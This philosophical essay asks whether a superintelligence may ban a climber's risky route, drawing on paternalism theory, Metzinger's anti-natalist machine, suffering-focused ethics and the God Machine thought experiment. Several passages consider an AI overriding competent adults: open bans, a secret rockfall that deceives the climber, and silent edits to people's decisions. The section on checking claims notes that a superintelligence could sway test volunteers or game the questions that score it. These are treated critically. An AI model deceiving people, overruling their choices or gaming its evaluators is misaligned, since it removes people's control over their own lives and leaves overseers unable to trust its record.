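Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why some paternalism is worse than others. Acting rationally takes three powers: seeing some options as worth considering (recognition), choosing among them (discrimination) and carrying out the choice (satisfaction). Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from ever learning of alcohol's appeal, which would interfere with recognition. She could exaggerate its dangers, which would interfere with discrimination. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could hide that a hard-drinking friend had called to invite him out, which would interfere only with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks hiding alcohol's appeal is the worst of these and hiding the call the least bad, because choosing what to aim at is more central to who someone is than carrying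 out the choice, and interfering with it shows more mistrust.

The ban's place on this scale is unclear. Closing the route doesn't change the climber's beliefs or wishes, so it seems milder than lying to her about nerve pain. Cholbi says something similar about tying a person to a chair to keep her from a dessert, though he adds that the tying may be worse for other reasons. But he also says that hard paternalism interferes with discrimination, because it overrules an end that someone has rationally chosen. The ban seems to fit both descriptions. Cholbi also intends the ranking only for comparing interference with the same end. Someone might object far more to being kept from her church than from her usual brand of pasta, and the summit is more like the church.

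*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* challenges the ranking itself. Some choices harm a person's future self in ways that would be wrong if done to someone else, and stopping them may be less wrong than Cholbi's account implies. Exposing a stranger to a 1 in 200 chance of years of nerve pain for one's own ambition would certainly be wrong. But the stranger would get nothing in return, whereas the climber's older self would have reached a summit she had wanted to reach for twenty years.

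### Is it still an insult if it is true?

The superintelligence correctly believes that the climber misjudges the pain. It is hard to see how a true and well-supported belief could wrong her. Fox reports David Enoch's argument that people have no moral right to the good opinion of others, who should form their beliefs on the evidence. In Fox's example, someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but has not wronged her. If the climber has a complaint, it must be about how the superintelligence acts on its low opinion of her judgment.

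Estlund's point that knowing better does not make anyone boss applies here too. In *Identity Threat*, Ursula can concede that Tina is better at choosing where to study without conceding that the choice is Tina's. Cholbi adds that respect for people's powers of choice has to include powers that sometimes go wrong, because everyone's do. Following Carter, he thinks people should largely set aside evidence that a competent adult chooses badly. He compares the paternalist to a judge who has heard inadmissible hearsay and must disregard it.

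The comparison is less helpful against an accurate superintelligence, because courts exclude hearsay partly for being unreliable. But Cholbi's more basic claim, that a competent person's will has authority simply because it is hers, does not depend on the evidence being unreliable. People who accept this claim will think the ban wrongs the climber however good the evidence is, but those who doubt it will ask why she should suffer just so that her will is respected.

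The insult may also be weaker when it comes from a superintelligence. Nobody feels slighted because a calculator is better at long division. If the climber's sister locked her in the house, the sister would be setting herself above someone who had always been her equal, but a superintelligence was never the climber's equal in that sense. Other people might still think less of the climber if they learned that the superintelligence did not trust her to decide whether to climb. The superintelligence could avoid singling her out by closing the route to everyone, but this would also stop climbers who had judged the pain correctly.

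Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can justify even the worst kind of paternalism, but the more central the power the paternalist interferes with, the greater the benefit has to be. Preventing an average of five days of nerve pain, when the pain will probably never occur, looks like a small benefit compared with the wrong of overruling a competent adult on something she cares about so much.

### What a count of pain leaves out

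Even the figure of five days assumes that the climber loses only the summit. If running her own life is part of what makes it go well, she also loses something by not making the decision herself. If that loss matters more to her than five days of nerve pain, the ban has made her life worse and the superintelligence has miscalculated. Domination and insult would be grounds for complaint even if the calculation were right.

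London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a similar idea into their account of what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. Drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, they connect a person's well-being with what she is able to do and be, and with her own plan of life. A system assists her if it helps her advance the plans that matter to her. They object to representing well-being on a single scale, because that assumes people can trade any part of life against any other. A calculation that converts pain, summits and choices into days makes that assumption. If they are right, there may be no exact point at which a ban becomes worthwhile, though some bans could still be clearly worthwhile and others clearly not.

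The harm to autonomy could also grow as the bans accumulated. A single ban might matter little to a woman. If the superintelligence also chose her job, her husband and her diet, each decision might spare her a few days of misery, but together they would leave her with a life somebody else had chosen. An accurate superintelligence would have to count the hundredth ban as more harmful than the first.

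Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, so for them autonomy matters only through its effects on experience. People usually enjoy making their own choices, learn from them and resent taking orders. Hedonists can count these effects, which account for much of the value of freedom in practice, but not a loss that nobody feels. Suppose the superintelligence secretly causes a rockfall that blocks the route. The climber thinks the rockfall was natural, is miserable for a month and takes up sailing. Her experience is exactly what it would have been if the rocks had fallen by themselves, so a hedonist would say her life has gone equally well in both cases. Many people would say that the superintelligence took something from her by causing the rockfall.

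The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold raise a similar worry in the University of Cambridge article. They suggest that machines might limit people's options so skilfully "that we don't notice the fences", and ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Even nudging, which is much gentler, makes people uneasy. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch writes that everyone at least suspects that nudging offends against autonomy, but that it has been hard to say why.

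The hedonist can reply that this unease comes from ordinary life, where manipulators often have bad motives and victims often find out, so it may mislead us about a kind manipulator who is never caught. This could be true, but it is a problem for anyone defending an open ban. A ban causes resentment that a secret rockfall would avoid, so a hedonist superintelligence that could keep a secret would have a reason to prefer the rockfall. Many people who could tolerate a ban would find the secret rockfall much worse.

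Treating autonomy as part of welfare makes restricting people harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, because enough of another good can outweigh the loss of autonomy. Quong criticises arguments from autonomy for permitting too much paternalism. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, replies that these arguments permit only weak interventions of strictly limited scope. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* is much more permissive. It finds no successful case against hard paternalism and suggests returning to Mill's broadly utilitarian kind of liberalism.

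The answer depends heavily on the odds, as it does under Raz's independence condition. If the risk were 1 in 2, each climb would cause the climber about 900 days of pain on average, and it would be much harder to believe that making this one decision was worth that much pain to her.

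## Can someone understand suffering and still accept it?

Suppose a second climber had the injury ten years ago and lived with severe nerve pain for five years before it went away. She remembers what the pain did to her sleep and her friendships, and she now wants to try the same route at the same odds. If the superintelligence would stop the first climber but let this one go, its objection really is to the first climber's ignorance. If it would stop both, it thinks pain should be given more weight than either climber gives it, and teaching them about pain would not change its mind.

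### From a count of suffering to a verdict

The benevolent machine in Metzinger's 2017 scenario arrives at anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to come into existence, or at least to be born human. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. People have built a superintelligence that respects their interests and values, and they accept it as an authority on ethics.
2. It finds that conscious beings suffer far more often than they notice, and that their lives almost never come out even neutral on balance.
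3. It finds that suffering is not joy in reverse. Someone who suffers urgently wants a change and feels her control slipping, and happiness has no equivalent of this.
4. It infers from people's behaviour that, without realising it, they care even more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness.
5. It attributes their resistance to "existence bias", an evolved readiness to do almost anything to go on existing.
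6. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that future people would be better off if they were never born.

The second step is a claim about how much people suffer. Metzinger admits that it may be false, or that people could make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to their brains. In his alternative "Scenario 2", the machine helps them do this.

The fourth step is about how much suffering should count. The machine's position here is weaker than it first seems. Metzinger does not believe in objective moral facts, so the machine cannot have discovered as a fact that suffering matters most. It has only tried to make people's own moral intuitions consistent. Suppose a woman accepts every finding about how much she suffers, thinks her values through, and still judges her life worth having. She has no further fact to learn. The machine could point out that her judgment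 conflicts with something else she values, but she could resolve the conflict by giving up either the judgment or the other value.

Metzinger (2016) had already assumed in *Suffering* that reducing suffering is much more important than maximising happiness, calling this an "unargued background assumption". The machine therefore concludes what Metzinger had assumed a year earlier. This is fine in a thought experiment, but it means the scenario gives little independent support to the priority of reducing suffering.

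The machine's verdict concerns people who do not yet exist, and Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill existing people. The machine could still apply its reasoning to the climber, since it aims to minimise pain. But it also aims to minimise the frustration people feel when they don't get what they want. A ban would certainly frustrate the climber's twenty-year ambition, whereas the nerve pain will probably never occur.

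### Which moments are worth reliving?

To show how people might overlook their own suffering, Metzinger imagines an afterlife with no new experiences. People choose moments from the lives they have led, and these replay in random order forever. He asks how many moments they would put on this "playlist for eternity".

He and his colleagues in Mainz put the question to a group of advanced philosophy students. For a week, a server sent each student ten text messages a day at random times, and the students decided whether they would take the moment just before each message into the afterlife. They kept between 0 and 36 moments each, with an average of 11.8, or almost 31%. In a second study, the researchers left out the afterlife and asked only whether the students would like to relive the moment in this life. The figure was a little over 28%.

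Metzinger says that these were pilot studies, that the data cannot count as significant, and that philosophy students are not a representative sample. Many messages also seem to have gone unanswered, since 11.8 is 31% of about 38 and each student should have received 70.

Someone may not want to replay a moment even if it wasn't bad. Most people wouldn't choose to replay brushing their teeth, but they don't suffer while doing it. When Riis and colleagues asked healthy people to rate their mood at random moments, the average was on the pleasant side of the scale. Someone could easily report a pleasant mood on average and still not want to replay many of those moments.

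Metzinger suspects that many moments people call neutral contain a mild frustration they have given up trying to change. He may be right about a dull afternoon at a desk, but his claim is hard to test if a report of feeling all right can count as a sign of unnoticed suffering.

The low scores surprised the students, and many started to explain them away. One said that a doctoral thesis adds more value to a life than pleasant moments do, while others said that peak experiences or longer stretches of time are what count. Metzinger calls these replies confabulations. He speculates that evolution has given people an overly optimistic story about their lives, which keeps them going when the present is unpleasant.

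That might explain why people say such things, but it doesn't show they are wrong. Suppose the climber's phone vibrated ten times on the day she reached the summit, and at nine of those moments she was cold, frightened or out of breath. She might choose to keep only the tenth moment and still be very glad she made the climb. She would not be deceiving herself about the other nine, because she could describe each accurately.

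### Is wanting to live a mistake?

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor agrees with much of Metzinger's outlook. Gloor sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering is more important than creating happiness, and finds merit in the concept of existence bias. But Gloor objects that a view which counts only suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

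If goals count, it is less clear that existence bias is a bias. A bias is a tendency to get something wrong. Accident figures can show that a nervous passenger overestimates the danger of flying, but there is no similar evidence that a man is wrong to want to finish raising his children when most of his moments are mildly unpleasant. He would be mistaken only if the quality of his moments were all that mattered, and he may not accept that.

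Gloor asks whether people who build a machine to work out their values should forbid it in advance from treating their wish to go on existing as a bias. A ban would spare them a conclusion they would hate, but it might also stop them from discovering that they really are biased. Gloor suggests that people might accept such a conclusion if the machine could eventually persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. That condition seems sensible, though Metzinger predicts that most people could never accept the machine's conclusion, however good its arguments.

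Existence bias is a poor explanation of the climber's choice. Mountains kill people, so a bias towards staying alive should make her too reluctant to climb. Gloor thinks it would be "extremely uncooperative" for people who give priority to reducing suffering to object if other people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with moments of fear and some aching muscles. Years of nerve pain are far worse than aching muscles, so Gloor's example doesn't settle the climber's case. But it suggests that a person can give priority to reducing suffering and still let others choose some of it for themselves.

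### Does preventing suffering come first?

Suffering-focused views give special importance to preventing suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), other things matter too under most of these views. Under the strictest version, strong negative utilitarianism, people should aim only to minimise suffering.

Knutsson and Vinding, who defend suffering-focused views, are mainly concerned with severe suffering, such as torture. They argue that relieving it is urgent, while giving more pleasure to someone with no problems is not, and that people use words like "emergency" only for the first. Urgency alone proves little, since relieving an itch can be more urgent than reading a good novel without mattering more. But it is hard to think of a pleasure that would make up for torture.

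Knutsson and Vinding also give weight to whether the victim accepts the suffering. If she finds it unbearable and judges that nothing could make up for it, they think others should respect her judgement. This reason is much weaker when someone willingly bears pain for her own purpose, though it may become stronger again if she changes her mind once the pain starts.

Critics say strict negative utilitarianism has absurd results. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world where billions are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarianism implies that creating nothing is better. It also seems to justify painlessly killing everyone, since this would end all suffering. Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories have worse implications. For example, ordinary utilitarianism could justify killing everyone painfully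 to create a happier population. They add that many suffering-focused views include rights or other principles that forbid such killing.

Tomasik, in *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, considers a different objection, that suffering seems to matter most only because the worst human pains are much more intense than the best human pleasures. If so, prioritizing suffering may itself result from ignorance of pleasures that no human has had. A superintelligence that knew such pleasures might think the climber makes too much of pain.

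In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that two plausible claims, with some standard assumptions about how to rank outcomes, imply that no amount of happiness for others could make up for one tortured life. The first claim is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Given the assumptions, this implies that even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The second claim is that adding happy lives to the world makes it worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad. So, however many happy lives there are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured life would be worse still.

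Mogensen doesn't say that people should accept this conclusion, and thinks its biggest drawback is that it appears to make human extinction desirable. The conclusion also concerns trade-offs between different people's lives, whereas the climber would be accepting pain in her own life for something else in that life. In a 1945 passage quoted by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Karl Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another ...". The Center's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes a view on which pleasure can outweigh suffering within a life but not between lives. Someone who held that view could care a great deal about preventing suffering and still not object to the climber's choice.

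### People who know the pain and accept it

Sigmund Freud spent years in pain from mouth cancer and the operations to treat it. According to Time's *Freud and Death*, the devices that replaced the lost tissue gave him sores, and he opposed drugs that might cloud his mind. Psychotherapy Networker's *Life, Death, and a Good Cigar* reports that late in the illness he refused anything stronger than aspirin, although his family, friends and doctors urged him to take painkillers. He would rather "think in torment" than not think clearly.

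Freud knew what the pain was like because he was feeling it when he refused the drugs. A superintelligence that felt exactly what he felt would have learned nothing he didn't already know. If it had drugged him anyway, it would have overruled the value he placed on a clear mind.

Larger groups of patients also provide evidence, though it is harder to interpret. Jansen, Kievit and colleagues (2001), in *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, asked women for the smallest improvement in their chance of five years without a recurrence that would make chemotherapy acceptable. Among the 38 women who were having chemotherapy, the median answer was one percentage point before treatment, midway through it and a month after it ended. Another 38 women, who were not having it, wanted between 12 and 15 points.

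If the treated women had badly underestimated how unpleasant chemotherapy would be, they should have required a larger benefit once they had been through some of it. But even before treatment, when neither group had experienced chemotherapy, they were willing to accept it for a far smaller benefit than the other women were. Jansen and colleagues think this is mainly because the women had reconciled themselves to a decision they had already made. The two groups also differed in age and in how many had children at home. The study therefore shows only that going through a harsh treatment need not make people less willing to accept it.

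Experience changes some patients' minds. *Satisfaction with treatment decision-making and long-term experiences of life-prolonging treatments* reports on 122 men with advanced prostate cancer. The share who said they would choose the same treatment again fell from 74% at the first follow-up to 66% at the last. In *Patient and Clinician Perspectives on Clinically-Meaningful Outcomes in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, researchers asked patients for the shortest extension of life that would matter to them, and then whether they would accept heavy side effects for twice that extension. The share who said yes fell from 70% to 43% between two interviews. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* reports that 39% of patients strongly regretted the radiotherapy, 34% mildly regretted it and 27% did not regret it.

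These patients knew their treatments firsthand and still disagreed about whether they were worth having. If understanding suffering always led people to refuse it, hardly any of them would have agreed to treatment again. Metzinger could attribute their willingness to existence bias, since cancer patients often accept suffering to stay alive. But that explanation doesn't fit Freud's refusal of painkillers, or a mother who refuses pain relief for her second birth because she wants to be fully alert when the baby arrives.

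### Should the self in pain have the last word?

The mother makes her plan when nothing hurts, and she may change her mind during labour. Many of the women did so in Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study, *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, which Read and Loewenstein cite. The superintelligence could argue that the woman in labour is the one who really knows the pain, so her judgement should replace the earlier one. It could likewise appeal to the judgement the climber would make in her third year of nerve pain, when she might bitterly wish she had stayed at home.

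A person in pain knows how bad the pain is, but she may be badly placed to judge what it is for. Metzinger describes pain as something that fixes a person's attention on itself and takes away her control over it. A woman in the middle of a contraction may be unable to care about being alert later, just as she could not fully imagine the contraction a month before. The second climber has been both in pain and out of it, and if she now thinks the summit is worth the risk, it isn't obvious why the opinion she held in her worst year should prevail.

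If the woman in labour asks for an anaesthetic, she should normally get it, because it is her body and her present decision. But this doesn't mean a doctor could have overridden her earlier plan to go without one just because he expected her to ask. Someone in pain can have authority over what happens to her now without having a veto over everything she chose before.

The climber's case is harder because nobody can end five years of nerve pain on request, so she has a strong reason to consider what she would think in the third year and to ask former patients whether they would take the risk again. But her chance of having the pain is 1 in 200, and if we judged risks only by the views of the people they harmed, we would rule out many ordinary activities. Someone in hospital after a car crash may sincerely wish she had taken the train, but this doesn't show that she was wrong to drive.

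Even people who have had extreme pain disagree about how much authority that experience gives someone. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) compares two people who survived terrible burns. Dax Cowart, injured in 1973, repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treatment and let him die. A psychiatrist found him able to decide, but the doctors continued treating him for 14 months with his mother's consent. Cowart later said he was glad to be alive but that the doctors should still have respected his refusals. He compared their attitude to a parent's when telling a young child that "it doesn't matter what you want".

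Andrea Rubin was burned in 2014 and sedated for about two months. During that time her friends pleaded with the doctors to let her die, but her father agreed to treatment. She says her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but the doctors would have been wrong to act on it. She also doubts that people with such injuries can decide in the early stages.

*Rights, Truth and Consent* (Pecorino, 2002) quotes Cowart as saying that the price in pain was "much too high". The law professor Robert Burt replies that Cowart did not understand how good his later life could be. If Burt is right, a person can know extreme pain as well as anyone and still lack the knowledge that the decision requires. After years of the good life Burt had in mind, Cowart still thought his earlier refusal should have been decisive.

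Cowart's case also makes it awkward for the superintelligence to rely on what a person wants while in pain. A rule of always following those wishes might keep the climber off the mountain, but it would also have required Cowart's doctors to let him die. A superintelligence that wanted both to ban the climb and to treat Cowart against his will would need a different principle.

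## Does the case change when the suffering is someone else's?

Suppose the climber's route runs above a busy footpath, and each climb carries a 1 in 200 risk of a rockfall that would leave a walker with years of severe nerve pain. The superintelligence closes the route because the walker would suffer and has not agreed to the risk. It could close the route for this reason even if it believed that the climber understood pain perfectly.

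Mill's harm principle allows forcing competent adults to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to others. A restriction for that purpose isn't paternalism, so justifying it doesn't require the ignorance and competence premises, and a much weaker authority premise is enough. Mill thinks that "even a private person" who sees someone preparing to commit a crime may step in. A passer-by doesn't have to be wiser than an attacker to pull him off his victim, and a superintelligence wouldn't have to be wiser than the people it restrained.

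Without the walkers, Mill would let the climber go, because a risk of 1 in 200 is a danger and not a certainty. He allows a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. But when the harm is not certain, Mill says that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

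But causing others pain is not always a reason for interference. Mill points out that whoever wins a job or passes a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment, and he thinks society should interfere only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal may cause more misery than a pickpocket does. A superintelligence would still have to decide which pain people have a right to be spared, and it could not do so just by perceiving the pain.

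The superintelligence might also claim to be a victim itself, because if it feels the climber's pain, she hurts it whenever she hurts herself. Yudkowsky's aliens object to human pain for much the same reason. But if being distressed by someone's choice gave a person the right to forbid it, parents could forbid any marriage that upset them. And if the superintelligence could alter its own empathy, as the aliens could, it could stop its own pain without restricting the climber.

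### The children who chose nothing

When Akon, the human commander, says that humans chose a life with pain in it, Lady Kiritsugu replies that this is beside the point. She grants that human adults have complicated theories in which pain can be better than pleasure, but her people have found that human children do not share the basis for these theories. Children in pain do not think about what it means, and "they only call for it to stop". She promises that her people will answer any child who calls.

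Akon's "we" covers only adults, who can accept pain for themselves but not on behalf of a four-year-old with an earache. Akon can't easily object to this argument, because he has just used it against the species that eats its young. He told Kiritsugu that those children do not share their parents' choice and are "unwilling victims". Being eaten alive is far worse than an earache, but the difference is one of degree, and some human children suffer terribly.

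One reply is that children have no settled views about anything. A child also calls for a vaccination to stop, and no sensible parent takes this as a considered judgment about vaccines. This shows that adults may sometimes override a child's cry, but not that their theories about pain permit them to let the child hurt. If the child has no view about the meaning of pain, adults need a reason based on the child's own good, as they have with the vaccine.

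A second reply is that parents already decide for their children, but most people accept parental authority only within limits. They would not let a father refuse his daughter an anaesthetic because he believed that pain builds character. In an interview with Protopapadakis (2018), *"Ethical Minefields" and the Voice of Common Sense*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu says the law should generally let parents select whichever embryos they like. He would allow coercion, however, to stop them from choosing an embryo whose life would contain so much unrelievable pain that it would not be worth living.

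The most persuasive reply is that removing pain might damage the adults these children become. Children born unable to feel pain (congenital insensitivity to pain) may bite their tongues badly, burn themselves or walk on a broken leg without noticing. Pearce notes that mutations in a single gene, SCN9A, can abolish the capacity for pain. Pearce also describes mice given extra copies of another gene, which learned better but were more sensitive to pain. Blocking the receptor involved reduced both their learning and their sensitivity. Mice are weak evidence about children, but the result suggests that pain might be hard to remove without affecting something else, such as learning.

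The aliens could answer that children need a warning, but not a painful one. Congenital insensitivity removes both the warning and the pain, so we can't tell from it which one keeps a child safe. A painless alarm would still have to make a toddler drop a hot pan at once, and a toddler might ignore an alarm that wasn't unpleasant. But even if children need some pain as a warning, that doesn't justify the pain of a child dying of cancer, which warns of nothing anyone can fix. Doctors already try to relieve such pain, and a superintelligence that made them do it better would be enforcing a standard most adults accept.

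Kiritsugu's argument supports only part of her people's plan, because it concerns children and the plan would change adults too. Her people could instead prevent pain during childhood and let each person decide, as an adult, whether to start feeling it. Akon, who is already an adult, could remain able to feel pain.

### Animals

Animals have no theories about the meaning of pain either, and never develop any. The second reply is also much weaker for animals. Parents who decide for a child are supposed to act for the child's benefit, but a farmer who raises a pig for slaughter is not acting for the pig's. Perceiving pain directly would be especially useful here, because a pig cannot tell anyone how much pain it is in.

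Pearce concludes that a mind that could take up every perspective would have no special reason to favour humans, and doubts that a kind one would wish to keep "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" on the planet. But people could change that guise without ceasing to exist, by no longer killing animals for food. If the complaint is about what humans do to animals, it gives the superintelligence a reason to close slaughterhouses, or perhaps to supply meat that no animal died for, but no reason to stop people from climbing mountains.

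People can accept this complaint without thinking humans are incompetent. Savulescu, who does not oppose human freedom, calls it moral hypocrisy to speak up for animals while keeping most domesticated ones in "grotesque factory farms", and expects later generations to see their conditions as the slavery of our time. Many countries already forbid cruelty to animals, so a superintelligence that closed the worst farms would be extending a familiar kind of law. Someone who thinks animal pain matters much less than human pain would object, but because of their view of animals' moral standing, not because of who understands suffering.

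It is harder to say where the protection of animals should end. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that insects are sentient and so numerous that their combined interests outweigh human ones. Ploughing a field or driving on a summer evening kills many insects. If each death counted as a harm that the superintelligence should prevent, the harm principle could restrict people far more than paternalism would. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a rule against harming others will leave people mostly free. One answer is to restrict only grave and deliberate cruelty, which would cover factory farming more easily than insect deaths from driving.

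### A machine that stops only the worst acts

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe a "God Machine" that limits people's freedom only to prevent serious harm to others. It monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes that person reconsider or forget the idea. It doesn't interfere with petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think any interference with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.

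Savulescu told Protopapadakis that the God Machine was a thought experiment and that he had not advocated building it. He meant it to show that freedom, though very important, can be outweighed. The law already forbids these crimes, but people can still commit them, which the God Machine would make impossible. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson say that if being unable to commit them is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it.

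If a man never wants to kill anyone, the machine never acts on him, and Persson and Savulescu think he is as responsible for his good behaviour as he would be without it. They compare him to someone who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He stays freely, they say, because the lock played no part in his decision. Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* that a person whose passport has been secretly cancelled has lost something even if she never tries to travel. So has a seriously ill man who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case he needs it, if the machine secretly replaces the drugs with sugar pills.

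Both sides seem to be partly right. The man's decision not to kill is his own, but he has also lost an option. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that Harris cares about choices partly because they make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the potential victim survives whatever anyone decides. But Harris's examples are so persuasive because people can have good reasons to travel or to end a painful illness. An option to commit murder is worth much less, and losing it is easier to accept.

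The machine's method is more troubling than its aim. Pugh uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to distinguish freedom of action from freedom of choice. In the novel, a treatment makes the violent Alex sick whenever he starts to form an intention to attack someone, so he can still want to attack but can't carry it out. The God Machine goes further by changing the decision itself. According to Pugh, the philosopher Christoph Bublitz thinks the freedom to *do* evil is not especially valuable but finds interference with the freedom to *choose* deeply problematic. If Bublitz is right, a superintelligence should jam an attacker's gun rather than alter his decision to shoot, since the victim would be just as safe.

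Harris also objects that people under the machine could not learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from small ones. They also quote Ivan Karamazov, who describes in Dostoevsky's novel how a couple abused their little daughter, and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) raises the related worry that people who know about the machine could not earn praise for refraining from murder. That would be a real loss, but few people would let a child suffer so that her parents could earn praise for sparing her.

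*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* points out that religious believers have long faced a similar question about why a good and all-powerful God would permit evil. One standard answer is that the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to justify the harm people do with it. Anyone who accepts this answer has a reason to reject the God Machine, though Ivan's question applies to God as well.

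The machine's power is harder to defend than its effect on murderers. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that the machine dominates people even when it does nothing, because it could use the same techniques to control any of their motives. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others would be permanently permitted. The machine would stop members of the assembly from moving an act off either list. This limits democracy, as Persson and Savulescu admit, but the list of permitted acts would also limit the machine. Climbing at one's own risk would naturally belong on that list.

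The lists would protect people only if the machine could not rewrite them. Harris thinks any machine able to do this job would have to think for itself, and might decide to intervene further. It could conclude, for example, that beautiful sights and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. A superintelligence that began by preventing torture might go on to prevent insults, broken engagements and lost chess matches, because these also hurt people.

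### The climber's own risk

Even a strictly enforced rule against cruelty would give the superintelligence no reason to stop the climber when the footpath is empty. Savulescu says that people should decide how much suffering they experience, and contrasts someone who chooses to run a gruelling marathon with someone forced to run on a treadmill. The climber is like the marathon runner. She may not meet Savulescu's high standard for an autonomous choice, which should rest on a "vivid imagination of all relevant alternatives", because she may not imagine nerve pain vividly enough. But her pain still wouldn't be harm to someone else, so the superintelligence would have to return to the paternalist argument to justify stopping her.

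The superintelligence might point out that a climber's injury would also affect her family, who could spend years looking after her. This is true of many accidents, and Mill's treatment of neglectful parents suggests a milder response than a ban. He would not punish a man for being idle, but if idleness kept the man from supporting his children, Mill would let the authorities force him to support them. The superintelligence could likewise require the climber to insure herself and provide for any children before she set out.

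If she wanted to take her eight-year-old son up the same dangerous route, the superintelligence could reasonably stop her. It would not need to claim that she misunderstood nerve pain, because the boy would be the one at risk.

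## How could the claim be checked, and what should come before any restriction?

The climber says the ban is a mistake. The superintelligence replies that she cannot understand suffering, and that anyone who cannot is bound to object. It can give the same reply to every other climber who objects, so no objection could ever count against its claim.

The reply could still be true. A toddler screams at a vaccination because she doesn't understand it, and her parents are right to go ahead. But they have separate evidence that vaccines work. Her screaming doesn't add to that evidence, because she would scream just as loudly at an injection of water.

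Suppose people would object to the ban with probability 0.90 if the superintelligence were right about suffering, and 0.95 if it were wrong. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely to be right should lower that estimate to about 48.6% (0.45 divided by 0.925) after hearing one objection. One objection is therefore very weak evidence against the superintelligence. A million objections might not add much, because people probably all object for similar reasons.

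Objections support the superintelligence's claim only if people would object *more* often if the claim were right than if it were wrong. If the two numbers were reversed, an objection would raise the probability that the claim is right slightly, to 51.4%, but agreement would lower it to 33%. The superintelligence can't count both responses in its favour by treating objections as proof of ignorance and agreement as proof of growing understanding.

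An objection may also contain a reason that other people can check. If the climber says the superintelligence has overlooked a new drug for nerve pain, they can check whether the drug works, whatever made her bring it up.

### Predictions that could fail

The superintelligence could do better by making predictions in advance. It might offer volunteers thirty seconds of nerve pain and predict that, a week later, they will agree that they had misjudged the pain badly enough to change a decision like the climber's. Suppose a volunteer would have an 80% chance of agreeing if the superintelligence were right and a 20% chance if it were wrong. Starting from a 50% probability that it is right, one volunteer who agreed would raise that probability to 80%, and one who disagreed would lower it to 20%. Three who agreed independently would raise it to over 98%.

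People in pain sometimes make odd choices, so the researchers should wait until the pain has gone before asking volunteers whether they have changed their minds. They should also give half the volunteers a different pain of similar strength, such as heat on the forearm. If both groups changed their minds equally often, that would probably mean that any recent pain makes people cautious, not that the volunteers had failed to understand something about nerve pain. The superintelligence should also predict which volunteers will *not* change their minds, because a prediction that everyone will is easier to get roughly right by luck.

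Another test, which would not hurt anybody, is to survey former nerve pain patients. If people object to the ban because they don't know what nerve pain is like, former patients should object much less often than everyone else. Few of them will be mountaineers, so the researchers would have to ask about risks in activities the patients care about. The superintelligence might reply that former patients have forgotten the pain, that current patients can't think clearly, and that the volunteers felt too little of it. Any of these could be true, but the superintelligence should say in advance whose disagreement would count against its claim. If nobody's would, it is again treating every objection as ignorance.

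Someone also has to score the superintelligence's answers. Rost points out that delegation normally works because people can monitor whoever they delegate to. With a superintelligence this could be reversed, because it would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. It might influence the volunteers, or learn which questions make its record look better than it is. Humans could reduce this danger by choosing the questions themselves and by testing it on old patient surveys that it has never seen.

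Even an excellent record would mainly give the climber a reason to believe the estimates. Raz and Estlund's work on authority suggests that a right to close the route would need a further argument.

### What the builders put in

Checking the superintelligence's predictions can't test its whole judgment. To conclude that the climb isn't worth the risk, it has to estimate the pain and also weigh that pain against the value of reaching the summit, and how it weighs them depends partly on how people built it.

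Gloor argues that there is probably no single correct way to teach a machine ethics. To give it ethical goals directly, its builders would need to know precisely what they meant by "ethics", and different people may mean different things. If they trained it on examples instead, they would have to choose and label them. They would also have to decide what it should infer from people's behaviour. If it assumed that people want whatever they choose, it could never detect their biases. If it tried to work out what people would want if better informed and more consistent, it would need a way to settle conflicts within a single person, and there are many ways to do that.

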